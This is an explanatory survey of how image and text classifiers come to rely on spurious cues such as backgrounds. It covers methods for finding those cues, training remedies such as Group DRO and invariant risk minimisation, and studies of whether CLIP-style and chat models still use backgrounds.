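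The new experiment is also limited to one type of network with default settings. It ignores whether a pixel counted for or against a label, which might have helped distinguish networks that learned the shortcut from those that didn't, but the user of a heatmap would face the same ambiguity. A highlighted watermark is a reason to run a counterfactual test, but on this evidence it is almost as likely to appear when the network has learned no shortcut as when it has learned one.

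### Searching for candidates and testing each one

Even a reliable counterfactual test requires a suspected cue. One solution is to automate the search for such cues, which researchers have tried with very different levels of access to the model.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), searched all 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Their method needs a network's weights and its labelled training pictures. For each category, it multiplies the values in the last layer before the output by the weights for that category. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pictures of a category differ most from one another. The score for category k becomes a sum of contributions α, one per direction, plus a constant:

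$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

For each direction, the method finds the training pictures with the largest contribution. It also starts from a plain grey picture and alters it to increase the contribution, which shows what the network responds to. If a person sees a bird feeder but no bird in the altered picture for "hummingbird", the feeder may be a spurious cue. Checking the ten directions for one category took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person reviewed the choices, 322 cues in 230 categories remained.

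Neuhaus and colleagues tested the suspected cues by searching nine million other photographs for ones that showed a cue but not its object. Four networks labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird", including two pictures with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet category. The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". The researchers kept only photographs that fooled the networks, so the examples show that a cue can trigger a label by itself, but not how often it does.

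The method is designed to leave out weaker cues, which raise a score but are not enough to trigger the label. It also requires a network trained to resist the invisible changes used in adversarial examples, because the altered grey pictures would otherwise look like noise. It would therefore probably miss the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found ordinary networks use. A person has to recognise the cue in a picture, which could be difficult if the cue is blur or compression.

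Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, assume much less access. Their method needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so it could be used on a commercial service that hides the model's weights and training data. An image generator turns a written description into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen label. One language model suggests how to change the description to raise the score, based on whether the score is rising or falling and how far it is from a high value. Another rewrites the description, and the cycle repeats. The result is a list of words and phrases that produced high scores.

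On Waterbirds and a celebrity face dataset, these lists revealed spurious correlations, and the method was competitive with methods that need weights or training data. But a high-scoring description can mix the target feature with a cue. If "a gull over the open sea" scores highly for "waterbird", the user still has to generate images of a gull in a forest and a sea without a gull to find out which part matters. The method can also find only cues that the language models can describe and the image generator can draw, so it would probably miss a particular hospital's metal token or the traces of heavy JPEG compression.

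For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the counterfactual test as well. The system needs labelled training examples and the classifier's output probabilities. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never". Each pattern is written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts that label more often than usual on examples that have the pattern but a different label. For each remaining pattern, one language model edits the text to remove the pattern, and another checks that the edit preserved the meaning relevant to the label. If the probability of the associated label falls reliably, the classifier was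 using the pattern.

The main test was a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the data, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this alone does not show that any particular classifier uses the word. Of ten candidate patterns, the system confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor, RoBERTa, on six. RoBERTa did not use the contradiction patterns that BERT used. On sentiment classification, the system found patterns that correlated with the labels but none that the classifiers relied on.

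UNMASK can miss a cue that no language model proposes or that cannot be written as a line of code. When several patterns occur in one text, the system by default removes them together, so a fall in probability may be due to only one of them. An optional filter discards any pattern present in nearly all examples of a label, on the assumption that it is part of the label's meaning. It would therefore also discard a spurious cue that almost always accompanied its label, which is the kind most useful to a classifier in training.

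## Training methods that aim to remove the reliance, 2017 to 2026

Once a developer has confirmed that a classifier relies on a cue, they can try to train it not to. The original photographs and labels may not be enough, since the background rule does better than the animal rule on the cow and camel collection. The remedies therefore add a group label for each photograph, a record of where it was taken, a guess at which photographs are exceptions, a description of the cue, or new pictures in which the cue fails.

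### Minimising the loss on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, needs a group label for every training photograph, such as "cow on sand". It minimises the average loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here n_g is the number of photographs in group g. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its overall error is 5%, compared with 10% for the animal rule. Group DRO uses the error in each rule's worst group, which is 100% for the background rule and 10% for the animal rule, so it favours the animal rule.

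Always training on the group that is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead gave each group a weight q_g that grows while the group's loss is high:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h \, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Each photograph then changes the network's parameters in proportion to its group's weight. Suppose a classifier follows the background with 95% confidence. Its loss is about 3.0 on the two rare groups, cows on sand and camels on grass, and 0.05 on the two common groups. Suppose also that all four weights start at 25% and the step size η is 0.1. If the classifier stayed the same, ten updates would bring each rare group's weight to 47.5% and each common group's to 2.5%, the reverse of their shares of the collection. In practice the classifier changes too, and a group's weight stops growing once its loss is no longer higher than the others'.

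Changing the loss was not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training photograph has almost no loss in any group. On the celebrity photographs, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Group DRO did much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, for instance with a strong penalty on large parameters. The network then had to get some training photographs wrong, and the loss determined which. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, worst-group accuracy with that penalty was 21.3% for ordinary training and 84.6% for Group DRO.

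A model's accuracy on small groups also tends to be lower on new photographs than in training. To correct for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training photographs in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds C/5 for the 25 cows on sand and about C/22 for the 475 cows on grass. The change raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search for settings, Group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

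A simpler alternative, sampling every group equally often, scored 88.0% on Waterbirds. On a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while Group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the groups' weights in advance, even if some groups are harder to learn.

Group DRO can only correct for the cues that define its groups. In the UrbanCars experiments, using it to reduce the networks' reliance on the background made them rely more on the other object in the picture.

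### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often encode the bird well even when their predictions depend mostly on the background. In their remedy, deep feature reweighting, they train a network as usual, then replace only its last layer with one fitted to a smaller set of photographs that has equal numbers from each group. Fitting the new layer amounts to a logistic regression, which they repeat on ten random balanced subsets before averaging the weights.

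With 25 photographs from each of the four cow and camel groups, the background matches the label in exactly half of them. Giving the background any weight in the new layer therefore doesn't improve its predictions, while the animal still predicts the label as well as before.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. It needed group labels only for the validation pictures. But Kirichenko and colleagues used those pictures to fit the new layer, whereas most competing methods used them only to choose settings, so the comparison slightly favours their method. They argue, however, that anyone who has group-labelled pictures should train on them.

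The balanced photographs should also be new to the network. If it has memorised the 25 cows on sand, it already classifies them correctly, so there is little error left to correct.

Retraining the last layer can only change how much weight existing features get. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures repainted in random styles. The share of its answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures had achieved 81%.

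### Looking for what stays the same across places

Invariant risk minimisation needs no group labels. The developer instead divides the training data into environments, such as photographs from different countries, in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a classifier that is the best possible use of its own features in every environment at once. Their practical version minimises

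$$\sum_{e} \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \bigl\| \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \bigr\|^2 \Bigr]$$

Here Φ is the network's score, R^e is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier w is fixed at 1. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if the scores were scaled slightly up or down.

Suppose half of the cow and camel photographs come from a country where the background matches the animal 92% of the time, and half from a country where it matches 98% of the time, for an overall rate of 95%. For a classifier that uses only the background, the best score to give its chosen label on the pooled data is log 19, or about 2.9. That score is too high for the first country, where the best score is log 11.5 (about 2.4), and too low for the second, where it is log 49 (about 3.9). A classifier that uses only the animal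 is right 90% of the time in both countries, so log 9 is the best score in both and the penalty is zero.

| | Loss, summed over both countries | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| Animal only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Always even odds | 1.39 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the classifier that uses the background has a lower total than the one that uses the animal. With λ at 1,000, the penalty adds about 16 to the background classifier's total, so the animal classifier's total is lower. The formula still needs the ordinary loss because a classifier that ignores the photograph (bottom row) is as stable as the one that uses the animal.

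Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on the coloured digits that Pezeshki's team later used. They trained on two environments, one where colour agreed with the label in 80% of pictures and one where it agreed in 90%. On the test pictures, where colour usually disagrees with the label, the method raised accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0%.

The guarantee for invariant risk minimization is much narrower than this result suggests. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment and others have a relation that varies. For linear classifiers, the method reliably isolates the stable features only if there are more environments than varying features. For example, if the background, lighting, season and camera angle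 all vary, four countries are too few. With too few environments, a classifier that uses only the varying features can have a lower loss than the best classifier that ignores them.

For nonlinear classifiers, they proved that there is a solution that behaves almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training data and incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinary classifier on data sufficiently different from the training environments. On such data, its accuracy is close to zero if the correlation is reversed. The proof shows that the penalty cannot rule out this solution, but not that training would find it.

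Invariant risk minimization has problems even in simpler settings. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), its penalty can be close to zero for an unstable classifier when each environment has too little data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a case in which the method prefers a stable classifier that does worse on new environments.

More recent work on text suggests that the choice of environments matters most. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways a cue can become linked to a label, on three collections of text. The cue's strength was typically 70% in one training environment and 90% in the other, and the test reversed the link between cue and label. Invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training on this test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points,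 but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on held-out data with the cue intact.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the cue and built the environments around it. They also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which avoids Rosenfeld's nonlinear case. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which the method helped little when the environments were different genres of text, but helped more when researchers made the environments differ in a known bias.

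### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Just Train Twice, which Liu and others proposed in 2021, trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the photographs the first got wrong. Instead of using group labels, it assumes that these photographs are probably exceptions to the spurious correlation.

If the first model follows the background rule, its mistakes are the 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass. Counting each of them 19 times gives every group the weight of 475 photographs. The background rule is then wrong half the time and the animal rule 10% of the time, so the second model does better by using the animal.

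This method works only if the first model relies on the cue but has not yet memorised the exceptions. If the first model trains for too long, it makes no mistakes on the training photographs, leaving none to give extra weight to. If it relies on the animal instead of the background, it misclassifies about 100 photographs of distant or half-hidden animals, and giving those extra weight does not reduce the second model's reliance on the background.

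The table shows the Waterbirds results that made these methods standard. The Group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the others come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation pictures | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation pictures | 74.9% | 92.9% |
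| Just Train Twice | Validation pictures, to choose settings | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Even Just Train Twice used some group labels, because someone had to know about the background to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to give the examples it got wrong.

### Penalising a region or removing a direction

A person who knows the cue can describe it to the training procedure directly. *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 method by Ross and others, penalises high attribution scores in parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. In general form, the loss becomes

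$$\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \sum_{j \in B} A_j^2$$

where B is the marked region and A_j is the attribution score of pixel j. For the classifier with one number for the background and one for the animal, the gradient with respect to the background is simply its weight w_b. The penalty is then λw_b², which pushes that weight towards zero and leaves the animal's weight alone.

In a deep network, a low attribution score is weaker evidence that the model ignores a feature. Penalizing the gradient would not have reduced the earlier one-feature model's reliance on its watermark, because the watermark's effect had levelled off and the gradient was already close to zero. Marking a region of the image also cannot isolate a tint that covers both the animal and the background.

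Class artifact compensation, a family of methods that Delzer and Bender describe and test, works on the network's internal values instead of the pixels. Like concept activation, it looks for a direction v that represents the cue, here by comparing photographs that share a label, some with the cue and some without. One way is to subtract one group's average from the other's. Comparing only cows with cows keeps the animal out of this direction. The projective version then replaces each photograph's internal values a with

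$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where v has length 1 and z is the average for photographs without the cue. This gives every photograph the same value along v.

In the two-number classifier, grass is 3 and sand is −3. If grass is the cue, the projection sets the background number to −3 for every photograph. With a weight of 3k on the background and k on the animal, cows score −8k and camels −10k. The classifier would answer "camel" every time, so the developer has to retrain the later layers to put the boundary between the two scores, after which only the animal can affect the answer.

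The projection also removes part of the target feature if the two directions are not at right angles. It applies to every label, even though a feature that is spurious for one label may be legitimate evidence for another. A newer version penalises the network's sensitivity to changes along v without changing the internal values. The developer can switch this penalty off for particular labels.

### Swapping backgrounds

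Another approach is to create images with the missing combinations of object and background. Roder and Schweighofer mark the bird in 287 Waterbirds pictures, using a coarse grid, and train a small network to find the birds in the rest. An image model then fills in the background where each bird was. During training, the method pastes each bird onto backgrounds drawn equally often from pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. With cows and camels, it would show each cow on grass about half the time and on sand the other half, even if the original collection had no cows on sand.

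They therefore ran the comparison twice, once with the whole training set and once with the two rare groups removed. None of the methods could use group labels to decide when to stop training. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| | All groups in training | Rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
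| 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | more than 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining had no examples from the rare groups to use in the right-hand column. The only groups left were waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so balancing them left the background as informative as before. The 2021 method also alters foregrounds and backgrounds, but it uses exact outlines of every bird.

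Group DRO's 82.2% is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. The experiments differ in several ways, but part of the gap probably comes from choosing when to stop training without checking performance on the worst group.

The quality of the filled-in background mattered little. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour lowered performance by only about two percentage points. Failing to cut out the whole bird did more harm, presumably because the leftover pieces stayed in the background and appeared with the wrong label.

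Background swapping reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy on a new dataset of vehicles in four kinds of surroundings, while ordinary training, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all scored below 10%. In four of six tests with dog breeds, it had the best worst-group accuracy among the specially trained models, but in the easiest of the six it scored 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. The method doesn't address cues on the object itself, and someone has to decide beforehand that the background is irrelevant.

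### Letting the classifier's own errors supply the pictures

Counterfactual knowledge distillation does not require anyone to name the cue beforehand. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, in practice a person who knows the subject, then decides whether the animal in the photograph has really changed.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a picture of a cow on grass, and the generator changes the grass to sand. The classifier then labels the picture "camel", but the teacher still labels it "cow". The method adds the edited picture to the training set as a cow, which gives the set more examples of cows on sand, the rarest kind of photograph. If the generator instead gives the animal a hump and a long neck, the teacher also labels it "camel", and the method discards the picture. The developer then trains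 the classifier further on the enlarged set and can repeat the cycle.

The share of edits on which the teacher agrees with the classifier measures progress and requires no group labels. The method can work even when the cue always predicts the label in the original data, but it needs a generator that can change the cue without changing the animal.

### Comparisons that lowered expectations

New methods usually look best in the papers that introduce them. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed invariant risk minimisation, compared many methods for handling new kinds of data and found that well-tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. WILDS, another large benchmark that year, found no consistent advantage for invariant risk minimisation or several other methods on naturally occurring differences between datasets.

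Simple methods that use group labels are also competitive. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, ordinary training on a random subset with equal-sized groups scored 89.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, 2.3 points below Group DRO. For the cows and camels, equalizing the groups would mean discarding 900 of the 1,000 photographs.

Delzer and Bender tested five methods in April 2026 under conditions closer to those of a small medical project. They used five image collections, four of them in two versions, for nine tests in all. Eight of the tests had only 800 training pictures, with 8 from each rare group, and 200 validation pictures, with 2 from each rare group. The cues included the opacity of a watermark, the colour cast of a hospital's microscope images, and the size of an ovarian follicle. Every method started from the same classifier, which already relied on the cue.

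The table averages the nine results with correct group labels. "All groups" is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

| | All groups | Worst group | Tests with the best result for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| Removing the cue's direction | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| Penalising the cue's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
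| Counterfactual distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

Counterfactual distillation was the most consistent method, but on one version of the cancer images, accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while accuracy over all groups stayed at 75.4%. The researchers could not find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether an edited tissue image was realistic.

There are reasons to discount its lead. Bender helped invent the method. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data rather than a person, so the method indirectly benefited from photographs the others never had. The generator made four edits of each picture, so a human teacher would have had to make about 4,000 decisions in each of the small tests.

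The poor results for last-layer retraining and Group DRO are also partly due to the set-up. Delzer and Bender set no photographs aside for last-layer retraining, so the method usually reused 32 training pictures that the network already classified almost perfectly. On the follicle images, where it had 93 pictures per group and the network had not memorised them, accuracy over all groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO started from a trained classifier with little training loss left, instead of training one from scratch. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing an existing classifier when few exceptions are available than about the methods in general.

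### Where the group labels come from

Four of the five methods needed group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, but the labels were usable in only five of the nine tests. The labels were almost perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. On one set of faces, only 20% of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put into a rare group belonged there.

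SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a cue other than the intended one. It sorted the blond and dark-haired celebrities by background colour instead of gender, and one set of tissue images by a black bar that appeared with only one label. Those cues may have been genuine shortcuts, but they were not the ones the researchers wanted to correct. Automatic grouping rarely worked, so the researchers drew most of the group boundaries by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have obtained the same labels.

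With two validation pictures in a rare group, choosing settings was partly luck. For the follicles, the version of the projection method chosen using the validation pictures scored 76.6% on the test, while another way of estimating the cue's direction, with the other settings unchanged, would have scored 81.1%. The penalty on the cue's direction was affected most, because it has many settings and small changes to them made large differences. In one test on faces, its accuracy was 68.7% with correct labels and 57.0% with labels from SpRAy. Another version trained on SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as with correct labels, but this could not be seen from the mislabelled validation pictures.

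### The condition that all the methods share

If all 1,000 photographs showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the labels would fit "animal" and "background" equally well. Group DRO would have no rare group to give more weight to, and nobody could assemble a balanced set for retraining the last layer. A first model would make no mistakes that revealed a reliance on the background, and the correlation would be perfect in every country.

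When the cue and the animal predict the label equally well in the training data, a method needs either information that identifies the cue or data in which the cue fails. Background swapping relies on a person to mark where the animal is, and counterfactual distillation relies on a teacher model to judge that an edited picture still shows a cow. Using a teacher requires the least knowledge of the cue, but the teacher can only judge the changes that the generator makes. If the generator never turns the grass to sand, for example, the teacher can't correct the classifier's reliance on grass.

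## Whether larger models trained on web data still use the background, 2021 to 2026

The remedies described so far correct a classifier trained for one task on one collection of pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the web, and it can classify pictures for tasks it never trained on. Training on such varied data has only partly weakened the link between cows and grass, and researchers disagree about how much of the remaining error comes from the background.

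### How CLIP labels a picture

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training brings the vector of each picture close to that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a description for each label, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP chooses the one whose vector points in the most similar direction:

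$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{\phi_I(x) \cdot \phi_T(t_c)}{\|\phi_I(x)\| \, \|\phi_T(t_c)\|}$$

Here φ_I(x) is the vector for picture x, and φ_T(t_c) is the vector for the description of label c. This is called zero-shot classification because the model uses no labelled examples of the task.

The background can still affect CLIP's prediction. If most pictures captioned "cow" show grass, training can pull the text vector for "cow" towards grass as well as the animal. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and that "cow" is (0.8, 0.6) and "camel" is (−0.8, −0.6). A close-up of a cow on sand might be (0.8, −0.6). Its similarity to "cow" is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and its similarity to "camel" is −0.28, so CLIP correctly predicts "cow". A distant cow on sand might be (0.28, −0.96), which changes the similarities to −0.35 for "cow" and 0.35 for "camel",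 so CLIP predicts "camel".

### Why web data seemed likely to help

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, argues that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit a pattern that holds only in a dataset it did not train on. CLIP cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven differently collected datasets by up to 75%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later found that this advantage was mostly confined to natural differences between datasets.

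The argument works for accidents of one collection, such as two rolls of film developed differently, but not for cues that are common across the web, such as cows standing on grass. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP must have learned the association between bird type and background from its web data.

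### What 194 models show about size

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that classify in the same way as CLIP. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The tests used ImageNet, the celebrity photographs (where gender is a cue for hair colour) and UrbanCars (which has two cues). The table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 would mean that larger models always performed better, and 0 would mean that the rankings by size and performance were uncorrelated.

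| | ImageNet accuracy | One cue, worst group | Two cues, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to performance on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% respectively on their worst group of cars.

The 0.05 figure depends somewhat on how the researchers worded the descriptions. With 80 other templates, two-cue performance had a correlation of 0.19 with model size and 0.49 with training data. Model size therefore seems to help a little, but much less than on ImageNet.

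Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with the same design and training data. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 percentage points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13.

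That average loss comes from the nine comparisons involving SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two related families of models trained on Google's WebLI dataset, where the larger model lost 14.9 points on average. In the other 17, the larger model gained an average of 1.5 points. Scores also varied unevenly with size within a family. Four CLIP models trained on the same data scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. These comparisons give no reason to expect a larger model to resist two cues better, but they do not establish that size itself makes models worse at this.

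A breakdown by group suggests why model size matters less on UrbanCars. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). Larger models thus gained most where the surroundings supported the right answer. But the number of cues may not fully explain the difference between the two tests, because one uses real photographs of faces and the other uses cars pasted into scenes.

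### Whether better data helps

Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on training data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. They attribute the 25-point gap to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different sets of models with different designs.

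The same study includes a more closely matched pair, DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which are filtered and unfiltered data from the same project at the same scale. Models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On the celebrity photographs, models trained on the filtered data scored 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered data. In comparisons where only the training data varied, models trained on larger and filtered datasets tended to do better, so filtering probably helps, though 25 points is the most favourable estimate.

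The study tested only models from one public repository, OpenCLIP, so it provides no direct evidence about chat models that answer questions about pictures or the largest closed models. It also included only two tests of spurious cues.

### Photographs of animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. They made a test called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background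 in the "easy" set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" set. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs. The table shows five models, from smallest to largest, all trained on the same two billion pictures. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

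| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and report that this still holds after adjusting for overall accuracy. But the ratio of mistakes on hard photographs to mistakes on easy ones did not improve. The largest model made fewer mistakes on both kinds, but still made almost twice as many on the hard ones. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a category from pictures that merely contained a known cue.

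More data of the same kind hardly helped on CounterAnimal. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion pictures reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Sarridis and colleagues found roughly the reverse on UrbanCars, where the amount of data mattered more than model size. Filtered data worked better in both studies. On CounterAnimal, the drop for ViT-L/14 was 16.0 points with the two billion pictures and 9.4 with the filtered DataComp set.

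Models trained on ImageNet often had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP models, but the test favours the ImageNet models because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose the photographs by looking for CLIP's failures. A similar search for ImageNet models' failures would have found different photographs.

### Whether the background makes the hard photographs hard

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object to attributing the whole drop in accuracy to reliance on the background, because a polar bear on grass may also be further away, dirtier or in an odd pose. They developed an attribution method that groups similar parts of a picture, hides one group at a time from CLIP's internal processing, and measures how far the picture's similarity to the chosen description falls. They count a mistake as background-driven if the parts that mattered most lie outside the animal.

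The CLIP model in the study mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. That is about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so the background explains roughly a tenth of the difference in error rates. In most mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

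This measure can miss a background that changes the classifier's answer. Suppose the animal adds 5.0 to the score for "jaguar" and 4.9 to the score for "cheetah", and the grassland behind it adds 0.1 to "jaguar" and 0.4 to "cheetah". "Cheetah" wins by 5.3 to 5.1. A heatmap for "cheetah" would highlight the animal, which supplied almost all of the score, but without the grassland the classifier would have answered "jaguar".

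Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals, placed them on a grey background and enlarged them. This reduced a large CLIP model's gap between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They used the correct label to choose the cut-out of the animal, but a method that did not need the label gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Background and framing together therefore account for perhaps two fifths of the original gap. The rest must have other causes, so CounterAnimal overstates CLIP's reliance on the background, though probably by less than the heatmaps suggest.

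Agarwal and colleagues also made a replacement test, COVAR. They used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories into 20 kinds of surroundings, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, with losses ranging from almost none for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing, although people rated the pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to a supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026).

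Making the object smaller had the clearest effect. For the same CLIP model, the share of mistakes driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%, which fits the earlier finding that backgrounds matter more for small objects. Model size made little difference. Among three models trained on the same two billion pictures, the share with small objects was 35.5% for the smallest model and 32.7% for the largest.

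### Models that answer questions about pictures

Chat models combine an image network with a language model, so they can answer questions as well as match descriptions. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for these models from real mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then selected 1,717 mistakes that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. For example, a model could answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visibly shining.

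For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue, which left 124 cues. This filter is fairly loose, because a difference of three pictures out of ten can arise by chance, but people had already judged each case plausible.

All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1%, and two open models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored 64% to 85%. The below-chance scores suggest that the cues led different models to the same wrong answers. These scores do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers started from one model's mistakes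 and kept only about 0.2% of the source questions.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on generated pictures for a varied subset of the cues and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original questions for those unseen cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned to use the whole scene.

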